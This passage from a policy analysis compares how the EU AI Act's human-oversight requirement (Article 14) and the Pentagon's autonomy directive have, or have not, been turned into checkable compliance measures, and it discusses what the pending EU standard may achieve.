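Of the four requirements, only Article 14 has clearly prompted work on how to check compliance. One explanation is that private companies will have to comply and may be fined if they don't. They want to know in advance what will count as effective oversight, and the authorities need an answer that will stand up in court. The Pentagon both writes its directive and judges compliance with it, so its reviewers can decide what "appropriate" means without a supplier or a judge demanding a definition.

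Another explanation is that the EU routinely asks for standards when it regulates products, and would probably have done so for any broadly worded duty, even one unrelated to human control. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Under either one, adopting a requirement does not produce a measure unless someone also has the task of producing it and a reason to finish. The EU's experience suggests that this work can take much longer than legislators expect.

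Time alone does not seem to be enough to clarify a requirement. The Pentagon's phrase is fourteen years old, and the 2023 revision did not explain it, though that would have been a natural opportunity. This doesn't prove that the directive has failed, since its reviewers may have applied a consistent standard in private, but buyers, allies and courts cannot rely on a private standard.

Better evidence about the European case should be available soon. If the final standard sets thresholds, or at least a common method for finding them, the early requirement will have led to a usable measure. If the standard mainly asks providers to document their own choices, auditors may end up checking documents rather than oversight. The requirement will first be tested in practice after December 2027, when an authority has to decide whether a recruiter who approves every ranking was ever able to reject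 one.
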